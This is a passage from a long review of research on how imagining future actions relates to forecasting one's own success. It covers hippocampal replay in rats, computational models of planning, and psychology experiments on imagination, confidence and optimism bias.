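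Imaging also provides little evidence that the brain assigns a probability to an imagined scene. McLelland and colleagues cite a study in which the right anterior hippocampus was more active when people imagined improbable events than probable ones. This is probably because improbable events are less like past experience and require more recombination of memories. If so, the activity reflects how hard the scene was to build.

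### From an imagined scene to a forecast

People could easily confuse how clearly they imagine an event with how likely it is. In experiments that Schacter and colleagues review, people imagined activities more vividly and in more detail when the setting was familiar. A student may therefore picture an exam in their usual hall more clearly than one in an unfamiliar building, even if they are equally likely to pass in either.

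Current plans also affect what enters the imagined scene. Ito, Terasawa and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous Activation of Event Details in Episodic Future Simulation*, had students memorise the steps for brewing coffee and for making a sandwich, then told them which task they would carry out the following week. The students spent about three minutes imagining the day of that session up to their arrival at the laboratory. Afterwards, the 25 students included in the analysis recognised words from the planned task slightly faster than words from the other one, although almost none of them had thought about the task while imagining the day. If intending to do a task makes its steps easier to retrieve, people may imagine their plan more readily than the things that could interrupt it. The experiment did not test whether this makes people overconfident.

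Confidence can also affect how people imagine the future. McLelland and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers led people to see themselves as highly capable. These people then imagined future events more specifically and in more positive words. A promising mental rehearsal may therefore not be independent evidence that an already confident person will succeed.

People forget some simulations faster than others. *Memories of the Future* (Szpunar, Addis and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people imagined positive, negative and neutral events, each combining a person, a place and an object from their own lives. The researchers later supplied two of the three elements and asked for the third. After 20 minutes, people remembered the positive and negative events better than the neutral ones, but after a day they remembered the negative events worst.

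Suppose a speaker imagines a presentation ten times, and it goes well in six. If the next day she remembers five of the good versions and two of the bad ones, the success rate among those is 0.71 instead of 0.6. Szpunar and colleagues measured memory for details, so it remains to be shown that people's forecasts become more optimistic in this way.

Recent theories describe the hippocampus in terms closer to a robot's world model. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) defines a generative model as one that represents the hidden causes of what one senses and can also produce new examples. A child who hears pattering on the window can infer the hidden cause, a rainy day, and then imagine rain tomorrow. In the paper's account, the brain infers a hidden cause Z from sensory data X by estimating p(Z|X), the probability of Z given X. It does so from p(Z),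 how likely the cause was beforehand, and p(X|Z), how likely the cause is to produce such data. To imagine something new, the brain starts from a cause and generates data that fit it.

Such a model could in principle produce a self-forecast the way a robot's rollouts do. The forecast's accuracy would depend on how often the model samples each cause, as well as on how realistic the scenes are. Suppose a speaker succeeds 90% of the time with friendly audiences and 40% of the time with hostile ones. If 60% of audiences are friendly, her true success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If she mostly remembers friendly audiences and imagines them 90% of the time, her forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, even if every scene is accurate.

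Practising on imagined examples would not correct this. Nalluru and colleagues compare the hippocampus with the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that learns in two phases. In the "wake" phase, the network infers causes from real data. In the "sleep" phase, it samples causes, generates examples from them, and learns to infer the causes from the examples. These examples follow the frequencies in the model, which may differ from those in the world. Such practice can make the speaker better at recognising a hostile audience, but it gives her no new information about how often she will face one.

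Much of the evidence that Nalluru and colleagues cite comes from rodents. For example, some hippocampal cells fire differently at the same spot in a maze depending on which way the animal is about to turn. The researchers suggest that replay generates new examples, but neither the cell firing nor replay shows that people estimate a probability by counting imagined outcomes.

Amnesia and brain imaging studies rarely compare what people imagine with what later happens, so they rarely test whether simulating an action helps people predict their own success. They usually score how rich, specific or coherent an imagined scene is. In *Neural Substrates of Semantic Prospection* (2016), researchers asked people with dementia "What will you do tomorrow?" and gave one point each for naming an event, a place and a time. Lunch at a sister's house at noon would get full marks even if the lunch never took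 place. The researchers checked improbable answers with people who knew the patient, which can catch an invented plan but does not measure how often realistic plans come true.

Ito and colleagues came closer to a usable design, because their students imagined a specific day and rated how feasible the imagined events were. But the researchers told the students at the end that there was no second session. If there had been one, and each student had first given a probability of arriving on time, the researchers could have scored those forecasts for calibration and discrimination.

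## Recordings of hippocampal replay before a choice

Researchers can study a scene a person imagines only after the person describes it, but they can decode a path directly from the firing of a rat's hippocampal cells and then watch where the rat goes. These recordings show that the hippocampus can represent a route the animal has not yet taken. Researchers disagree about whether the animal uses this representation to choose, and none of the recordings shows an animal estimating its own chance of success.

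### Decoding a path from cell firing

A place cell is a hippocampal cell that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. In replay, these cells fire again in order while the rat is still, either resting or pausing during a task, according to *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018).

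Replay usually coincides with a sharp-wave ripple, a burst of electrical waves in the hippocampus at 150 to 250 cycles per second. Ripples occur when the animal is still, eating or asleep. While it moves, a rhythm of about eight cycles per second, called theta, dominates. Place cells can also fire in sequence within a theta cycle.

Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), in *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, describe the decoding in detail. They first recorded cells while rats ran through a maze, and calculated each cell's average firing rate in each of 200 short stretches of track. They then looked for ripples during which a rat was almost still and its cells as a group fired far more than usual for at least a tenth of a second. They cut each of these events into overlapping windows of 20 milliseconds and calculated how well each position on the track explained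 the spikes, or single firings, in each window:

P(position | spikes) ∝ f₁^n₁ × f₂^n₂ × … × e^(−τ(f₁ + f₂ + …))

Here f₁ is the first cell's usual firing rate at that position, n₁ is the number of spikes it fired in the window, and τ is the length of the window. The last term accounts for cells that stayed silent.

Suppose one cell fires 10 times a second at the feeder and once a second at the junction, and a second cell does the reverse. In one window, the first cell fires twice and the second doesn't fire. The score is 10² = 100 for the feeder and 1² = 1 for the junction. The last term is the same for both places because the rates add up to 11 in each. The feeder's probability is therefore 0.99. With only one spike from the first cell, it would be 0.91.

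If the most probable position moves steadily along the track from one window to the next, the event may be a replay. To rule out coincidence, Ormond and colleagues scrambled the cells' firing maps in two ways, 1,000 times each. They counted an event as a replay only if its positions moved more steadily than those in 99.2% of the events decoded with each kind of scrambled map.

Only 98 of the 912 ripples they recorded after introducing shocks to the maze passed this test. Other methods accept far more. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) used a decoder that allows for many speeds of movement and found continuous sequences in about 95% of ripples, including many that stayed in the part of the maze where the rat was. The results of replay studies may therefore differ partly because the studies count different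 events.

All these decoders can only return a position on the track, because their firing maps include only positions. If a rat's brain also represented how likely it was to reach the end, the decoders would not detect it.

### Evidence that replay serves planning

In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when rats paused at a junction, the position decoded from their hippocampal activity swept ahead of them, first down one arm and then down the other. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found a regular alternation in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, with hippocampal activity switching between two upcoming paths eight times a second, one path in each cycle.

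These sweeps do not guarantee a good choice, even though they look like a comparison of options. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021) found that sequences extended further ahead of rats as the animals learned where a reward was. This growth was similar whether the rat then went to the right place or the wrong one, although the study found other differences between correct and error trials.

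*Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) provides some of the strongest evidence that replay can predict a route. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. The chocolate alternated between a "home" well, which the researchers changed each day, and an unpredictable well. For the first 19 trials of the day, the unpredictable well was different each time, so each trip home in those trials started from a new place but had the same goal.

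The researchers recorded between 103 and 250 place cells at once. While a rat was away from home, its cells fired in sequences that ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. The sequences also matched the route the rat was about to run more closely than the one it had just run. This was true during the first 19 trials too, so the rats were not just replaying earlier trips. When a rat went somewhere other than home, the sequences matched that route instead and represented the home well less.

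Two other findings support the idea that replay is used for planning. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes work by Singer and colleagues with rats in a two-choice maze. Once the rats were choosing correctly more than 85% of the time, replay just before the choice was more likely to show the correct path than the wrong one. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats saw food in one of two arms they had not yet entered. While they rested afterwards, their place cells fired in an order that matched their later runs along the arm with food. The hippocampus may therefore be able to simulate a route the animal has never tried.

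Replay can also precede avoidance. In 2017 Wu and colleagues gave rats shocks in one part of a track. When the rats later turned back before reaching the shock zone, their place cells had just replayed the path into it. A planner could well use such replay, but it makes the planning hypothesis harder to test, because an animal may replay a path before it either takes that path or avoids it.

A match between replay and the next move also doesn't show that replay caused the move. The rat may already have decided, since *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* decoded the rat's choice from ordinary firing before the two routes split.

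### Evidence that replay serves memory

Gillespie and colleagues designed a maze that separates the next choice from past rewards. Eight arms led from a central area, and only one gave a large reward. Each of four rats had to find this arm and keep returning to it. After the rat had earned between 4 and 15 rewards, the researchers moved the reward without warning. Before every choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which left time for replay.

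The arm the rat was about to enter appeared in replay slightly more often than chance in some rats but not in all. If replay reflected the rat's plan, it should have favoured this arm. Instead, it strongly favoured the arm that had held the previous reward. While the rats were searching for a new reward, about 20% of the replays of other parts of the maze were of that arm, compared with 12.5% if all eight arms were equally likely. This preference lasted through at least two further changes in the reward's location, although the rats themselves stopped favouring the old arm within a few trials. Among arms that had not held the reward that session, replay favoured those the rat had not visited recently.

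Replay of the old goal arm did not change how likely the rat was to visit it, so it did not work as a warning. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay preserves memories of places where the animal has found rewards and of places it might otherwise forget.

This could explain part of what Pfeiffer and Foster found, because their home well was both the rat's next destination and a place where it was repeatedly rewarded. In the eight-arm maze, replay of the current goal became consistently more common only after the rat had collected about five rewards there. But past reward does not explain why the sequences in the open arena changed when a rat headed somewhere else. The tasks also differ in that a rat starting from a new place in the open arena has to work out a route, while a rat in the maze can run down the arm it remembers.

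Ormond and colleagues used a maze with three arms, two of which gave the rats shocks. All four rats learned to take the safe arm almost without error. Most of the 98 replays occurred at the main feeding place, where a door held the rats for ten seconds between trials. Only eight occurred at the choice point, and these came from just two rats. Overall, replays represented the arm the rat entered next no more often than expected by chance.

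In two of those eight events, a rat replayed a shock arm and then took the safe one. Another rat twice replayed a shock arm followed by the safe arm, but on trials when the researchers had closed all but one arm, so it had no choice to make between them. Ormond and colleagues think replay more likely helps store memories, but they do not rule out planning. They had few replays to analyse, and a planning rat might have replayed either the safe arm or the ones to avoid.

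### Replay in people

Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, looked for both functions in the same task. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, millisecond by millisecond. Because it cannot pick out single place cells, they trained a program to recognise the brain activity that each of 12 pictures evoked. They then tested whether the activity for one picture tended to follow the activity for its neighbour in a learned sequence.

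The participants learned two "worlds", each with two paths of three pictures. Every path ended in a reward of 0 to 9 points that changed gradually. Each world had two starting screens, with different symbols that led to the same two paths. Someone who earned 9 points from one screen and then saw the other had to use their knowledge of the paths to find the same reward again.

On trials where the starting screen had changed, replay before the choice was stronger for both the path people went on to choose and the one they rejected, with about 70 milliseconds between pictures. Replay could therefore help people compare options without predicting which one they will take.

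After people saw their points, replay instead ran backwards, with about 40 milliseconds between pictures. Paths from the other world appeared more strongly if people had seen that world less often in recent trials. When this replay was strong, people's next choices in the other world followed the expected rewards more closely. This suggests that replay can support planning before a choice and memory after it. But timing alone doesn't explain the differences between all the studies, because the rats in the eight-arm maze replayed old goals both before and after choosing.

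### Two models of what replay is for

In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule that could explain both forward and backward replay. In their model, replaying a step updates the agent's estimate of how much reward an action will bring. The agent replays the step with the highest priority, which is the product of two quantities:

priority = gain × need

Gain is how much extra reward the agent would earn on its next visit to a place because the update changed what it does there. Need is how often the agent expects to visit that place, with visits in the near future counting more.

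Suppose an agent expects 0.5 units of reward from turning left at a junction and 0.4 from turning right, so it always turns left. If a replay raises its estimate for the right turn to 0.8, it will switch, and the gain is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The replay's priority is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 if the need is 2, but only 0.03 if the need is 0.1.

Need is high for places just ahead, which favours forward replay before a journey. After an unexpected reward, gain is highest for the step that led to it, then for the step before that, which produces backward replay. Replaying a shock zone can also have high gain if it stops the agent from going there. The persistent replay of old goals in the eight-arm maze is harder to explain, because it had no visible effect on where the rats went.

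Counting replays would give an agent that follows this rule a poor forecast of its own success. Suppose the agent has only one route home and learns that it works 40% of the time, not 90% as it had believed. Its self-forecast should fall by 50 percentage points, but the gain is zero because it will take the same route anyway. The rule selects replays for their effect on choices, so the share that end in success need not match the agent's real success rate.

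Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, modelled how replay could improve an upcoming decision. Their agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. It has 20 seconds to find a hidden goal in a small maze and return to it as many times as it can, starting from a new place each time. At every step it can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or perform a rollout, which takes 120 milliseconds.

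Each rollout covers up to eight moves in the agent's learned world model. The network then receives as input the imagined moves and whether they reached the goal. The agent becomes more likely to make a rollout's first move if the rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it failed.

A rollout takes 0.3 times as long as a move, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the journey by more than 0.3 moves on average. During eight million practice episodes, the agent learned when to pause for a rollout, and it eventually used about 30% of its steps for rollouts. It collected fewer rewards when the researchers prevented rollouts or shuffled their timing.

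Ninety-four people navigated the same kind of maze. Like the agent, they paused longer when far from the goal and before the first move of each journey. On average, the correlation between a person's thinking time and the agent's probability of starting a rollout in the same situation was 0.19. Controlling for distance to the goal reduced it to 0.07, while distance alone had a correlation of 0.27 with thinking time. The model therefore partly predicts when people pause, but it adds little beyond the fact that longer routes take more thought.

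Jensen and colleagues also compared the agent's rollouts with existing recordings from rats in a maze whose walls and goal changed between sessions. The rats' replays crossed walls less often than chance and passed through the goal more often. A rat was more likely to make the first move of a replay if the replay had reached the goal without crossing a wall. This difference didn't appear when the rat didn't know where the reward was.

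When a rat produced three or more replays in a row, the later ones were more likely to reach the goal, as expected if each replay improved the rat's policy. The increase was clear for the third replay but uncertain for the second. Jensen and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that rats stop replaying once a replay succeeds. A rat that already knew the way would also tend to produce both successful replays and correct moves.

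### Experiments that disrupt replay

Researchers can test whether replay matters by interfering with it. Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments in which electrical stimulation interrupted ripples in awake rats. This impaired the rats' working memory, which holds information for the current trial, but not their memory for facts about the task that stay the same across trials. The stimulation disrupts ripples regardless of which path is being replayed, so these experiments cannot show whether replaying the upcoming route has an effect that other replays do not.

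In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026) studied rats running between water wells on a straight track, where one of the goals moved between blocks of trials. In the three seconds before a run to this goal, replay concentrated on the stretch between the rat and the goal. When the researchers used light to silence cells in the nucleus reuniens, a region that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus, the content of the replay sequences changed but their number did not fall.

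With the region silenced, sequences were about as frequent and as long as normal, but they favoured the movable goal less. A classifier could normally identify the current arrangement of goals from 60.8% of the sequences, where chance was about 55%. With silencing, this fell to 58.4%, which was not reliably better than chance. The rats performed correctly 86.5% of the time with silencing and 89.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

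The rats could therefore reach their goals even when replay pointed to them less clearly. But earlier work had shown that rats can learn and perform this kind of task with a damaged hippocampus, so the result provides little evidence about tasks that require the hippocampus. The silencing also lasted for the whole session and weakened information about the goals while the rats were running, so any effect on behaviour would have been hard to attribute to replay alone.

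### Routes, values and chances of success

Suppose a rat can walk to one drop of water or jump a gap to reach three, and it clears the gap 40% of the time. To simulate the jump, its brain has to represent the places along the way. To value the jump, it has to work out that jumping yields 1.2 drops on average, more than the walk yields. To forecast its own success, it has to estimate its 40% chance of clearing the gap. You can't tell this chance from the value alone, because a guaranteed reward of 1.2 drops would have the same value.

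Value equals the probability of success only in special cases, such as when every success earns one unit of reward, failures earn nothing and delay doesn't matter. Jensen and colleagues' network estimates the value of its current situation, but this estimate covers all predicted future rewards, so it isn't the probability of completing one journey.

Most of the recordings concern only the first of these abilities. The rats could always run down the arm they had chosen, so their mistakes were about where the reward was. The people in the study by Wimmer and colleagues always completed the path they picked. Replay before their choices was stronger when the two options were worth more on average, but only if the starting screen had stayed the same. The task was also not designed to decode values. A test of self-forecasting would have to vary the difficulty of an action, for instance by widening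 the gap, while keeping the route and the reward the same.

A study can also miss a forecast of success if it analyses only successful trials. In *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation*, Crivelli-Decker, Clarke and colleagues (2023) scanned 23 people as they planned routes through a virtual zoo. Activity patterns in the hippocampus were more alike for two routes to the same goal than for two routes from the same start to different goals. But the researchers analysed only the trials on which people then made the correct moves, so they could not compare planning before successes with planning before failures.

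Rats do seem to judge their chances in other settings. In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to sort mixtures of two odours. While the rats waited for a reward, cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired at rates that reflected how likely the choice was to be correct. This is confidence in a decision the rat has already made, and the recordings do not show that it came from simulating an action.

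Gillespie and colleagues came closest to testing whether replay forecasts success. They trained a statistical model to distinguish correct choices from errors using how often the rat had just replayed the next arm, the last arm, the current goal and the previous goal. The model performed at or near chance. Replay of other parts of the maze, whichever arm it showed, was more frequent before errors, perhaps because the rats were uncertain or distracted. A researcher could treat a burst of such replay as a weak sign that the rat was about to make an error, but there is no evidence that the rats used it that way.

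## Experiments on how imagining an action affects people's confidence

Unlike rats, people can tell researchers how likely they think they are to succeed. In psychology experiments since the 1970s, imagining an event has often made it seem more probable to people. Few of these experiments checked whether the event later happened, so most of them cannot show whether imagining makes forecasts more or less accurate.

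### Ease of imagining as a measure of probability

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people judge many probabilities by running a mental model of the situation and noticing how easily it produces the outcome. They compared this to Monte Carlo methods, such as counting a robot's successful rollouts, but in their account people judge by ease instead of counting. That would explain how someone who pictures a job interview once can still put their chances at 60%.

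How easily people can imagine an event is an imperfect guide to its probability, because they find some changes to a story much easier to imagine than others. Kahneman and Tversky told students about Mr. Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at a junction. They asked the students to complete his family's thought, "If only...". When the story said that Mr. Jones had taken an unusual route home, 33 students changed the route, but only 8 did so when he had taken his regular one. Nobody suggested that he could have reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. The students mostly undid the accident by making the day more normal, and rarely by adding an unlikely event.

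Someone who simulates a plan in this way tends to leave out the surprises that make plans fail. Kahneman and Tversky also observed informally that how plausible a scenario seems depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. Someone who judged the earlier 30-step task by its weakest step would forecast a 97% chance of success instead of about 40%. Imagining the failures one at a time would not help much, since each has only a 3% chance of happening and no single story of failure is convincing.

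Kahneman and Tversky offered these biases as hypotheses because they had little research to draw on. Later researchers tested related ideas by comparing how long people expected a task to take with how long it actually took.

### Imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better record. Imagining a success may therefore make it seem more likely without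 changing what people expect of the games leading up to it.

Similar effects occur when people imagine events in their own lives. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1982 study in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested then believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe. Imagining an action can thus make a person more likely to take it, in which case a higher forecast is partly justified.

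Sherman and colleagues also tested what happens when an event is hard to imagine, in an experiment first published in 1985. Students read about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. As the simulation heuristic predicts, imagining the disease with familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, while trying to imagine the other version made them think it less likely.

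*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed this research and gave a different explanation. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits what they know, looking for supporting evidence and neglecting the alternatives. On this view, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it, whether or not they picture anything. Carroll's results fit both accounts, since students who also explained the imagined event gave the same predictions as those who only imagined it. The disease experiment fits the simulation heuristic better, because in Koehler's account even people who struggle to imagine the outcome have assumed it is true.

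Naming an outcome in a question may be enough to inflate people's forecasts of it. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) studied predictions about what would happen under a given condition, such as the price of oil if Iran stopped supplying it. People overestimated the probability of the stated outcome even though they were not asked to imagine or explain it. The researchers suggest that stating an outcome draws attention to whatever makes it plausible. If so, asking someone "How likely are you to pass?" could itself raise their estimate.

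Repetition can strengthen the effect. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students list people, places and objects from their own lives, then combined these at random into cues. The students used the cues to imagine 90 positive, negative or neutral future events, each involving a person, a place and an object. The next day they imagined half of the events four times and the other half once, and rated each event's plausibility from 1 to 5.

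| Average plausibility | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive events | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative events | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral events | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increases in plausibility ratings for positive and negative events were moderate to large relative to their variation between students (d = 0.72 and 0.89). The increase for neutral events could be due to chance. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger gains in ease, detail and emotional arousal, so ease may be only part of the explanation.

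Repeated imagining therefore does not always make people more optimistic. A nervous student who keeps picturing a failed exam may come to find failure more plausible, even though the exam has not changed. The events in the experiment were random combinations that the students had never considered, so their initial opinions may have been easy to change.

### Recent tests with positive events and personal goals

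People who have just imagined happy events may guess that the researcher wants optimistic answers. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2024), in *The implicit power of positive thinking*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring reaction times. Their 73 students answered "true" or "false" to statements such as "I expect success". In some blocks they answered as an optimist would, and in others as a pessimist would. The researchers took faster answers in the optimistic blocks as a sign of optimistic expectations. Between tests, 36 students imagined positive future events for seven and a half minutes, while the others pictured neutral scenes such as an airport baggage claim.

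Imagining positive events made students readier than the neutral group to affirm that they did not expect bad things to happen (d = 0.68). It had no clear effect on the other three types of statement, and the difference was no longer detectable after a ten-minute break. On the measure that changed, the positive group's score rose from 0.05 to 0.26, while the neutral group's fell from 0.27 to 0.12. Because the positive group started lower, part of the apparent benefit may be due to chance differences at the start evening out.

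Hallford, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Selective effects of focusing on spatial details in episodic future thinking*, guided 54 people through imagining positive events they had chosen. Before the sessions, participants rated their control over the events at 5.9 out of 9 on average. The average was 6.3 after they described the people, objects and actions in each scene, and 6.8 after they described its layout. Their rating of how likely they were to do the activity stayed at about 7.1. The question about control also asked how easy the activity would be, so the control ratings may have risen only because participants found the activity easier to picture. The study also had no group that repeated the ratings without imagining anything.

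Personal goals are closer to self-forecasts, because people already have reasons to think about their chances of achieving them. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* (Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues, 2026), 187 students rated nine of their goals on several scales from 0 to 6, including how likely they were to achieve each goal and how much control they had over it. One group then repeatedly imagined achieving the goals. A second group imagined other positive events, a third neutral scenes, and a fourth searched for tilted letters on a screen.

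None of the imagery tasks raised the students' ratings of their chances of success. Ten minutes later, the group that had imagined achieving its goals rated success as 0.31 points less likely than the letter-search group, after adjusting for earlier ratings. In both groups that had imagined positive events, ratings of control rose mainly among students with many depressive symptoms. After the delay, this increase remained only in the group that had imagined events unrelated to its goals.

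The students may have had little room to become more confident, since their average rating of success was already about 4.7 out of 6. They also imagined the moment of achievement, such as walking across a stage to collect a degree. A simulation that starts with success leaves out every step at which the attempt could fail, so it gives students little reason to revise their forecasts. Some researchers have tested a correction called mental contrasting, in which people also imagine the obstacles.

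### When researchers check the outcome

When imagining a task raises a person's confidence, their forecast may become more or less accurate, so researchers have to measure performance as well as confidence. Suppose a person's forecast of their chance of success rises from 50% to 60%. The new forecast is more accurate if they succeed 70% of the time, but less accurate if they succeed 40% of the time.

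*Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) tested how watching a skill without practising it affects people's confidence and performance. In one experiment, 193 students watched a video of an expert hitting the bull's-eye with a dart, either once or 20 times in a row. According to Kardas and O'Brien's article for the Association of American Universities, some students then predicted their score for a single throw, while others actually threw. Students predicted higher scores after 20 viewings than after one, but those who threw scored no better. Because different students made the predictions and the throws, the experiment shows that the extra confidence was unjustified on average, but not whether the better throwers knew they were better.

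In further experiments, people made the same mistake about the moonwalk and a computer game. Kardas and O'Brien suggest that watching teaches people which steps to take but not how the steps feel. When people who had watched a juggling video then held the pins, they became less sure that they had improved. If they had been simulating the action, their world model lacked the feel of the pins, and holding them for a few seconds supplied some of it.

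Watching someone perform a skill can inflate people's confidence that they could do it themselves, even when the skill takes hundreds of hours to learn. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* (2022) found that people became more confident that they could land a plane after watching a three-minute video of a pilot doing so. The study did not test whether they could land one, but it is safe to assume that the video did not make them able to.

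Thinking about success can also change the performance a person is trying to predict. In the 1986 study *The impact of hypothetical explanations on performance*, Fairey asked some of 120 participants to explain why they might succeed or fail on a word puzzle test. Those who explained a success did better on their first task, whether it was that test or a set of anagrams. Explaining a failure worsened performance only among people with low self-esteem. Neither explanation affected performance on a second task. Researchers testing whether imagining misleads people therefore have to measure performance with and without it, as Kardas and O'Brien did.

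### Allowing for one's own scatter

Studies of rapid aiming measure forecasts in another way. Starting in 2003, Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy had people touch a small circle on a screen within a fraction of a second. Touching the circle earned them points, but touching a second, overlapping circle could lose them up to five times as many. Because people had to reach quickly, their touches scattered around the point they aimed at. The best aiming point was therefore some way from the penalty circle, at a distance that depended on how widely the person's touches scattered.

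People shifted their aim away from the penalty, and shifted further when it was larger or closer. Most earned nearly as many points as an ideal player with the same scatter could have. They didn't have to state a probability, but choosing a good aiming point requires some estimate of how often each aim will lead to a hit, a miss or a penalty.

However, a player can score close to the maximum while misjudging her own accuracy, and where she aims shows the mistake more clearly than her score does. Suppose a target strip is 18 mm wide and worth 100 points, and any touch to the left of it loses 500. A player's touches scatter with a standard deviation of 6 mm. Her best aim is 3.6 mm to the right of the centre, which scores an average of 71 points per touch. If she believes her scatter is only 4 mm, she will aim 1.6 mm to the right and average 66 points, still 93% of the maximum. But she will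 expect to hit the target 96% of the time, when she will actually hit it 85% of the time.

In 2013 Hang Zhang, Nathaniel Daw and Maloney studied what people believe about the scatter of their own touches when aiming at a target. People's touches typically spread further in one direction than in the other. But when asked which of two differently shaped targets would be easier to hit, most people chose as if the spread were the same in all directions. People can thus have a useful model of their own variability that is wrong in its details.

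Pascal Mamassian found a clearer case of overconfidence in 2008. Participants pressed a key in time with a predictable visual event, and the rewards and penalties favoured pressing slightly early or late. They shifted their presses too little, as if their timing were more consistent than it was. The result may differ from those of the aiming studies because people can see how far a touch missed, while an error of a few hundredths of a second is hard to notice.

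Practice matters for the same reason. People in the aiming studies usually made hundreds of touches and saw immediately where each one landed. A person who remembered every touch could estimate the size of their scatter with a standard error of about 4% after 300 touches, compared with more than 20% after ten. Someone who learned only whether each touch hit or missed would need more attempts to estimate it equally well, because they would not know how close a hit came to the edge.

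The accuracy of these players is therefore weak evidence that people can simulate an unfamiliar action well. They may have simulated each reach, but they could also have relied on a record of past touches, which is a more detailed base rate. A person preparing for their first job interview has no past interviews to draw on.

### Optimism about the future in general

People may also start with a general tendency to expect good outcomes. According to *Do children and adolescents have a future-oriented bias?* (McCormack, Burns and colleagues, 2018), considerable evidence shows that people rate imagined future events as more positive than remembered past events. Some studies find the same in children.

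In 2007 Tali Sharot and colleagues looked for the basis of this optimism by scanning people's brains as they remembered past events or imagined future ones, such as winning an award or going through a breakup. Participants felt that positive future events were closer in time than negative ones, and experienced them more strongly. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and part of the anterior cingulate cortex were less active when people imagined negative future events than positive ones. The difference in the cingulate region was larger in people who scored higher on an optimism questionnaire.

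If good outcomes are easier to imagine, people could overestimate their chances, like the speaker who mostly pictured friendly audiences. But the researchers did not check which imagined events later happened, and someone whose life goes well would be right to imagine mostly good events.

In a second study, published in 2011, Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan tested why experience does not correct optimism. Participants estimated their own risk of 80 misfortunes, including robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate they saw the average risk for people like them, and later they estimated their own risk again. They changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate (good news) than when it was higher.

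Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues argued in 2016 that this task can produce the pattern without any bias. Suppose a woman believes that the average risk of a disease is 30% and that her own is half the average, or 15%. She learns that the average is 20%. This is good news, and she sensibly lowers her estimate of her own risk to 10%. But researchers using the task class it as bad news, because 20% is higher than her first estimate of 15%, so she seems to have responded to bad news by becoming more optimistic.

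People who think their risk is above average can be misclassified in the opposite direction. But if more people place themselves below the average, most of the mistakes fall among the "bad news" trials and make people seem to ignore bad news. Placing oneself below the average need not be wishful thinking, because when a small group carries most of the risk of a disease, most other people are below the average. Shah and colleagues simulated agents that updated their beliefs rationally and found that they too could appear optimistic. They also ran five experiments, using several methods of analysis, and found no evidence of optimistic updating.

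Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the experiments by Shah and colleagues had confounds of their own. After correcting for these, they found optimistic updating for positive events as well as negative ones. An artefact of using only unpleasant, uncommon events should not look like optimism when the events are pleasant. In 2022, however, Jason Burton, Harris and colleagues found the same lopsided updating for neutral events, which people had no reason to hope for or fear. Lopsided updating is therefore not enough to demonstrate optimism, although some people may still update optimistically.

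Even if the bias is real, it concerns the risk of misfortunes largely outside a person's control. Researchers did not follow the participants for decades to see who developed Alzheimer's disease, so the task measures how people revise their forecasts, not how accurate those forecasts are. It provides little evidence about whether someone who imagines a jump will misjudge it.

### Hard tasks, easy tasks and other people

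"Overconfidence" can mean overestimating one's own performance or overrating oneself against others, and tasks that increase one often reduce the other. Don Moore and Paul Healy showed this in 2008 by having people take short quizzes of varying difficulty and estimate both their own score and other people's. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than others, and on easy quizzes both tendencies reversed.

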